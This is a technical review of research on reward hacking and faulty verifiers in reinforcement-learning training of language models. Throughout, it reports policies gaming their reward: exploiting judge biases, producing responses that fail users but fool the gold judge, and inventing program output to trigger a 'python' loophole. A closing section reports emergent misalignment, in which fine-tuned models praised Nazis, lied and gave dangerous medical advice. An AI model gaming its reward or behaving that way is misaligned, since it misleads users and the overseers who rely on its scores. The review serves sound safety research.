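A judge may have a bias that training never exploits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment that adds known biases to a judge, so that researchers can see when the reward diverges from response quality. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of eight such biases after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss a bias that matters later.

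A judge's accuracy before policy training is also a poor guide to what happens during that training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, their gold standard. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then trained policies against the small judges and had the gold judge score the policies' responses.

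| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | low |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning | 89.3 | high |

The judge with the highest agreement produced policies with low gold scores, while policies from the judge with the lowest agreement scored high. Among the judges that scored immediately, larger ones delayed the decline in the gold score, but neither larger size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

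The high scores were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of the successful policies, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The responses consistently failed to do what the user had asked, but were very effective at getting high scores from the gold judge. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, and it still scored the responses highly.

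The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, although it had never trained against that model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well there.

This result complicates every experiment that uses a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth, including Gao and colleagues' gold reward model and the three-model panel in the rubric study. The panel counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it, so a wrong credit would not be counted if the response persuaded even one model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. For open-ended tasks, that may require people with enough time and information to check the answers.

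## Faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning

On open-ended tasks, nobody knows exactly how often a judge is wrong. Arithmetic and programming are easier to study, because researchers can start with a verifier they trust, add errors of a chosen kind, and measure the effect on the policy.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A correct response then gets a mark of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong one with probability 0.1. A perfect verifier would give average marks of 1 and 0. The errors have therefore shrunk the gap from 1 to

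J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so a verifier's general leniency or strictness cancels out. Only the gap between the rates at which it accepts correct and incorrect answers matters. Statisticians call this gap Youden's index, or J. If J is 0.7, each update pushes the policy, on average, in the same direction as a perfect verifier would, but only 0.7 times as strongly.

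Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the marks, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the full factor is

J × (standard deviation of the true marks / standard deviation of the noisy marks)

With the same error rates, the factor is about 0.70 on a question that the policy answers correctly half the time. On a question it answers correctly only 5% of the time, the factor is 0.45, because false positives add variation to marks that would otherwise nearly all be 0.

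Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where such updates lead. In the simplest version of their model, p is the share of the policy's responses that are wrong, and training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / s) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the noisy marks. Only J can change sign, so it decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong responses get higher marks on average than correct ones, and the policy collapses. As long as J is positive, errors change how long learning takes but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training without errors.

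To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit-test results at random, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
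| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The drop below J = 0 is as sharp as the model predicts. The "not fate" half of the claim remains untested because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still behind the clean one.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, which El Mansouri and colleagues' factor may explain. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, the factor is 0.52 with false negatives alone and 0.23 with false positives alone. False negatives should do more harm once most responses are correct, because they then add most of the variation. Rad and colleagues' equations also imply this, because late in training the share of wrong responses falls as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them. For random errors, Rad and colleagues' warning that false positives are especially dangerous may therefore hold mainly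 when the tasks are hard for the policy.

### How much random error training tolerates

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate verifier errors comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the marks of all four responses, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0, which gives a J of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. The policy uses the same parameters for every question, so the 60% of questions with correct marks can outweigh the 40% with reversed marks. Training failed when they reversed the marks for half of the questions.

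Lv and colleagues suggest that a response with a wrong answer may still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded the use of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then fell as responses grew so long that they hit the length limit before giving an answer. For this model, most of the gain evidently did not depend on accurate grading. Researchers dispute how far such gains reflect real learning, since Qwen2.5 models may have seen MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

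The tolerance does not carry over to every model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of questions reversed, although J was 0.4. The tolerance may also depend on whether the errors affect whole questions or individual responses. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected errors on individual responses to have little lasting effect, but a later study of code generation cited by Gupta and Joshi found that individual errors did more harm. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing only 10% of individual marks lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

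Lv and colleagues found a similar but weaker tolerance of errors on open-ended questions. A policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75%-accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65%-accurate model by a net 25%. The least accurate reward model also gave most responses similar scores, which may have weakened the signal further.

El Mansouri and colleagues report much larger losses from random errors. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or the harder MATH benchmark.

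| Model and test | No errors | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Llama-3.2-1B had the largest loss, 30.7 points, with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives. Here, a Qwen model lost half its accuracy under errors that barely affected a Llama model of similar size, so Qwen models do not always tolerate noise better than Llama models.

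El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion, so "rate, not fate" applies only without the penalty. But the penalty in these experiments was probably too weak to explain the losses. By the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(J/β). With β = 0.01, as in the study, and J = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 22,000, which takes a question from 5% correct to over 99.9%.

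A more likely cause is that El Mansouri and colleagues removed clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how much one update can gain from a change in probability. In a short test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring a standard limit raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. That test included no error-free run, so clipping may improve training even without errors. The study also used only one random seed, which makes the differences between models hard to interpret.

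### Errors that the policy can learn

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 to study verifier errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. A program can generate endless sums of this kind and compute the answers, so the researchers could track true accuracy while a faulty verifier graded the responses for training. Each run had up to 500 steps, with 64 new sums per step and four responses to each sum. Both models started at roughly 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

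The study distinguishes four outcomes. Training is ideal when the verifier makes practically no errors. It is delayed when true accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends near the same level. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well short of that level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new sums.

| The verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
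|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true total | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
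| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo's loss of 13.5 points under random rejections is large to call a "delay", and longer training might or might not have closed the gap. Otherwise, systematic false positives did lasting damage, while systematic false negatives mostly did not.

A policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. If a verifier rejects every answer on a whole subject, the policy can't avoid the error this way because it gets no useful signal on that subject.

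A systematic false positive lets the policy earn full reward without solving the problem. A verifier that accepted answers within a fixed distance of the correct one was accepting nearly every wrong response by about step 50. All four responses in a group then usually received a reward of 1, so their advantages were 0 and learning stalled.

The collapse with "python" shows the limits of J as a predictor. That verifier never rejected a correct response, so its J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could not fall below zero. Rad and colleagues' model would therefore predict learning or, at worst, drift. But their model assumes the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response, and here the policy could produce a kind of wrong response that always passed.

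### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

The policies learned the behaviour that normally goes with the rewarded word, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. A response beginning with "Certainly" usually continued with ordinary working, much of it correct. A response containing "python" presented a short program and its output, which the model made up because it could not run the program. In one response, it gave −33.05 for a sum whose true total was 79.637.

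Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect verifier. Suppose the policy gets 20% of its answers to each sum right, so the true marks have a standard deviation of 0.4. If responses with a certain phrase are right 30% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +0.25. If they are right 10% of the time, the conditional advantage is −0.25.

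The researchers then built verifiers that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. They tested 51 phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses, with one training run per phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
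| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

With the phrase "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat the prompt's instructions instead of answering. The phrases "to the result" and "add the first" fit naturally into correct working, so they became more common as correct working did and led to plateaus. "Let me verify" was rare at first and had a negative conditional advantage, and the policy stopped using it.

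A phrase that always earned full marks could still disappear if it was rare. With four responses per sum, a phrase that appears in 5.9% of responses turns up in about 22% of groups, compared with 42% for a phrase at 12.8%. In groups without the phrase, the verifier makes no errors and rewards correct working, which contains the phrase less often than average. A rare phrase probably dies out before the policy has been rewarded for it often enough to keep using it.

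The same verifier can therefore ruin one model's training without harming another's. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and improved as if the verifier were perfect. A less reliable loophole also did less harm. When "python" earned a false positive only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the loophole, and training was nearly normal.

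### A narrower error that did more harm

Egashira and colleagues also took the verifier that accepted answers within a set distance of the truth and removed half of its range, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the true total, or only below it. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the original, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

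The likely reason is that a lopsided range of accepted answers moves the safest answer away from the truth. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the truth, a policy that makes small errors does best by aiming at the truth, in the middle of the range. If the verifier accepts only answers from the truth to 10% above it, a policy that aims at the truth earns nothing whenever it falls slightly short. Aiming about 5% too high is safer, so the reward pushes the policy towards overestimates.

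### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

A perfect verifier may be affordable for part of training even when using it throughout is too expensive. Egashira and colleagues alternated between perfect and faulty verifiers. In the runs that had plateaued, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly replaced the plateau with slower improvement. In the runs that had collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step.

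In most cases, the policy kept using the rewarded pattern but learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so its marks neither helped nor harmed training, and the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. A policy that appears to work well can therefore keep a habit it learned by exploiting a verifier's error.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But they come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers planted, usually one at a time.

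### Leaky unit tests

Ordinary unit tests contain unintentional errors. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out over repeated attempts as random errors do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a policy trained on such tests was rewarded for wrong programs but did not learn to produce more of them.

Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained one group of policies on the original tests and the other on the extra ones. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and used the same 250 tasks, the same five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

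The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But policies trained on those tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others on held-out tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The extra tests were also sometimes wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, and only 48% were actually incorrect, though that still means well over a thousand incorrect programs were rewarded.

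The share of false positives started at its long-run level and did not grow during training. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs, and Zhang found 55 different wrong programs in the largest group of errors, with no sign of a common trick. This is probably why the policy did not exploit the tests. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is little help on the next, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

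Experiments with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model gave similar results, but none of the three models tested had more than 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger policy, or one trained for much longer on larger programs, might find a weakness that many test suites share.

### How often real verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, published in October 2026, finds that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong responses or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct responses. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually because the program could not handle a difference in language, formatting or notation. Settings alone can have a large effect, with four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly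 rewritten answers.

Existing unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, found that for 28.5% of sampled tasks, a wrong repair passed the tests. Tests written by language models can instead reject correct programs. In the same audit, 61.9% of model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Models acting as verifiers lean towards accepting, with some exceptions. The table combines rates from the survey with El Mansouri and colleagues' measurements, and J is calculated from these rates.

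| Verifier and task | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B reward model, code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong responses for the three reward models by altering correct ones, so the rates may differ on a policy's own mistakes. Every J in the table is positive, so if the errors were random, a policy could learn from any of these verifiers, although slowly from the last. The table cannot show whether a policy would find a pattern that the verifier always accepts, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than the error rate.

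Their evidence for that conclusion includes real verifiers as well as planted errors. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs against a model judge collapsed on mathematics problems. Natural false negatives, however, lowered performance only modestly: a policy scored 51.8% when trained with a rule-based checker and 54.5% when a small model overturned the checker's rejections of correct answers.

The research covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers used for long agentic tasks, but no study that trained a policy against those verifiers to see how their errors affect it.

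## Training the same model on correct and incorrect answers

If a reference answer is wrong, training rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, however well the verifier compares answers. The most direct way to measure the harm is to train the same model several times with the same algorithm, changing only what is rewarded.

### Gains without correct answers

One such experiment started a dispute that continues today. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

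| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect labels, the researchers used the untrained model's most common answer to each training problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. This run therefore used a different and probably harder set of problems than the run with correct answers, so the labels weren't the only difference between the two runs.

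Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the wrong and random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025 from any reward other than correct answers. The questions in that competition postdate the model's training data.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, which it could not run. Of those responses, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Making the model start its response by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

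Code helps this model, so rewarding only the word "python" also improved it, unlike the models that Egashira and colleagues trained. But code cannot be the whole explanation, because when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only in responses without Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

### Rechecking the wrong answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers from that experiment and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form.

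They then rechecked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a mathematics checker and a GPT-5 judge compared the "wrong" answers with those lists. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 3%.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong answers and on three alternatives:

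| Training signal | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Highest on all three groups of tests |
| Verified wrong answers | Below correct answers by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC |
| Any answer in a box | Similar to verified wrong answers, or up to 5.6 points higher |
| Random whole numbers as reference answers | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model |

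AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and some of the questions were published after the model was last updated. For the random condition, Zhu and Kang gave each problem a fixed random number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, whereas Shao and colleagues flipped a coin for each response in *Spurious Rewards*. The collapse in the last row therefore does not refute the earlier result for random rewards.

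The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were, and errors did harm at every level.

Zhu and Kang conclude that training on wrong answers came within 5 points of training on correct ones in the earlier experiment because some of the "wrong" answers were actually correct. This probably explains only part of the result. If the loss grows roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels, making 16% of the labels correct would recover only about 1.5 points. The length of training may matter as much. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model trained on wrong answers peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, while the model trained on correct answers improved until about step 600. The original experiment stopped at 300 steps, when the gap would have been smaller. Zhu and Kang's learning rate was also ten times the one Chen,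 Li and colleagues (2025) used in *Exploration vs Exploitation* to match the original settings. None of this weakens the finding that a model trained to completion scores about 9 points lower with wrong answers than with correct ones.

### What the wrong answers took away

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't capture all the damage from training on wrong answers. Pass@k measures the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Across the tests, the model trained on wrong answers scored slightly higher than the starting model on one attempt but up to 6.1 points lower on several. It had become more consistent but had lost some solutions that it could previously find. Training on correct answers raised pass@k at every k tested.

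The model's responses on AIME were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens after training on wrong answers and 1,343 after training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a sign of weaker reasoning, which is plausible on hard competition problems, although length alone does not prove it.

Changing the algorithm did not make up for wrong answers. Zhu and Kang trained on data with half the answers wrong, using five variants of GRPO designed to make training more stable or less biased. None beat ordinary GRPO on the same data by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct answers. One variant corrects the reward using the error rate, which Zhu and Kang set to its true value. But the correction assumes that errors are independent of the question, and the error rate does not identify which answers are wrong.

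### Why a plausible mistake differs from a random answer

A reference answer affects GRPO only if some response matches it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore separate wrong labels that the policy can produce (active) from those it cannot (inactive).

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to the train question from the first section. Two give the correct answer, two and a half hours, ten make the same subtraction error and give three and a half, and the other four give assorted wrong answers. The table shows the advantages under four reference answers.

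| Reference answer | Responses that match | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| The common mistake | 10 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| An arbitrary answer that one response happens to give | 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| Something the policy never writes | 0 | none | 0 |

When the reference answer is the common mistake, training rewards most responses and substantially penalises the few correct ones. Zhu and Kang saw signs of this in training, where the average reward was 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with correct ones, and the policy's entropy (how varied its output is) was 9% lower. They call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the policy is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and so stops exploring alternatives. A developer who watched only the training reward would think the wrong labels were working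 better.

A random number used as a label seldom matches any of the model's responses, but when it does, GRPO strongly reinforces that single response. The responses reinforced this way share no sound method, so the policy may learn to guess. This could explain why random numbers did more harm than plausible mistakes, though Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation. Responses with plausible mistakes give an answer in the right format, and their reasoning is often mostly sound. Shao and colleagues suggest both as reasons why wrong answers can still improve a model.

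Inactive labels do harm only by wasting questions. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and made some of the labels inactive by replacing the answers with text that the model was unlikely to write. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 24.8% to 44.5% when 10% of the labels were inactive, but only to 36.1% when half were. This loss should be smaller for a developer who has more problems than training requires.

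Correct labels elsewhere in the dataset can partly offset active ones. In another run with half the labels wrong, Yang and colleagues took the policy's most common answer to each training question. At first, it became correct more often on mislabelled questions almost as quickly as on the others, because learning to solve one problem helps with similar ones. Later, the mislabelled questions fell behind. In a simplified model, the correct answer keeps gaining on the wrong label as long as the share of wrong labels is below

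γ·G_c / (γ·G_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how much learning on correctly labelled questions helps with mislabelled ones. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The limit is higher when the problems are closely related than when each needs its own method.

### Errors by human labellers

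The wrong answers in these experiments came from models or random number generators. To study human errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a database query. They drew 600 training examples at random. One author proposed corrections where needed, and a second checked them. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

They then trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original examples and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a part of BIRD in which another group had already corrected 161 of the 498 examples. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher. The variant of GRPO that uses the error rate did not reliably close the gap.

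This is the most practically relevant result in the paper, since the labels came from a widely used dataset and the models were much larger than those in most studies of faulty rewards. It does not show whether correction helped because the original queries had taught the models mistakes or because they had given no useful signal on many questions. Correcting an ambiguous example also means choosing an interpretation, and if the people who corrected the test made similar choices, some of the gain may come from learning those conventions.

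### Why random rewards can help

Wrong answers may still contain useful information, but coin flips contain none, so their expected effect on the policy should be zero. There are several competing explanations for the gain.

The simplest explanation for the gains from incorrect answers is that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with published scores for the same models. Most of the papers underreported them, so some of the apparent gain may only be the model learning the format of the test. This evidence is limited because they compared published figures and did not retest every model in one set-up. But Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, the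 standard text that wraps a user's message. Much of the gain from training only brought the model back to that level.

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random, coin-flip rewards to clipping, which typically stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds 20% of the starting value in one update. A token with a probability of 10% reaches the limit at 12%. A token at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Random rewards, whose effects would otherwise cancel out, can therefore make the model more likely to write what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though results varied widely between runs.

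Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the training algorithm. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient, left accuracy flat. GRPO and PPO changed it considerably, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO made the model drift towards the one it was more likely to pick at the start.

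Chen and colleagues dispute this account. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when clipping was off and sometimes fell when it was on. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less persuasive than the runs because it ignores direction. Large updates in random directions can cancel out over hundreds of steps, while small updates in a constant direction add up.

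#### Contaminated tests

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both rates were zero on a newer test. If so, random updates might make Qwen better at retrieving memorised answers.

To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones quickly ruined its performance. The evidence that the model had memorised MATH-500 is strong, but this comparison is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gain on MATH-500, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing code without running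 it may help less with long calculations.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too, so contamination cannot explain every case.

#### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues think that stronger models benefit because fewer of their responses are wrong and can earn a reward by chance. If n of G responses are correct, coin flips deprive the correct ones, on average, of a learning signal of

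n(G − n) / G

For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or only two are correct. In each case, the loss equals the entire signal that a perfect verifier would have given to the correct responses. The formula helps explain why training with random rewards is steadier for a strong model, but not why accuracy should rise.

Their experiments do suggest that the model's strength plays some role. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model gained from random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that surprising results like these depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by pass@k. These results do not rule out contamination, because the models that the Llama model was derived from also showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

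Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the quality of its responses. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after training on more specialised data.

| Source of the responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
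|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the gain depends on something about the model besides the responses it produces. But the best runs are misleading, because random rewards usually help much less. In the second row, the 16 runs gained 72 points in total. About 66 of those came from the run that reached 80%, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. Nobody could have identified the successful run without correct answers to test it on.

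In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A model that began at 20.5% still reached 68.5% in its best run if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without it. Training evidently drew out a way of responding that the model already had. Clipping, memorised answers and useful habits could all contribute to this, probably in different proportions for different models. In a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues say such gains can occur without any "genuine capability improvements".

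### Which claims of robustness survive

Zhu and Kang studied fixed errors in the reference answers, so their results do not contradict the evidence that training tolerates random grading errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which reports such evidence, draws new artificial errors each time a prompt comes up, and says that these experiments do not cover a verifier's persistent blind spots.

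The reversed marks that Lv and colleagues used lie between these cases, because they reward every wrong answer to a question and not just one. The losses on MATH-500 are still similar, at about 4 points with 40% of questions reversed and a little over 3 points in Zhu and Kang's runs with half the answers wrong. The models and algorithms differed, but part of the dispute seems to be about whether to call the training robust or the errors destructive when the loss is this size.

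The evidence does not support the claim that wrong answers teach a model almost as well as correct ones. The claim came from experiments on one family of models, using a test those models had partly memorised. The training data included correct answers, and training stopped early. Random rewards do improve scores on some tests, but those gains are not evidence that a model can do without correct labels. To measure what labels contribute, a developer should compare them with a reward for format alone, on new questions and over several runs. By that standard, the answers verified as wrong gave no benefit and made results worse on some tests.

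## When training on wrong answers changes wider behaviour

Training a model on wrong reference answers lowers its accuracy in the subject they cover and can also change its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data.

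*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. Both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be just a loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice that only gives more of it does not qualify.

### The same code with a stated purpose

The original experiment had two controls, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original study. The second is more informative because the model learned to write the same responses and only the reason for them differed.

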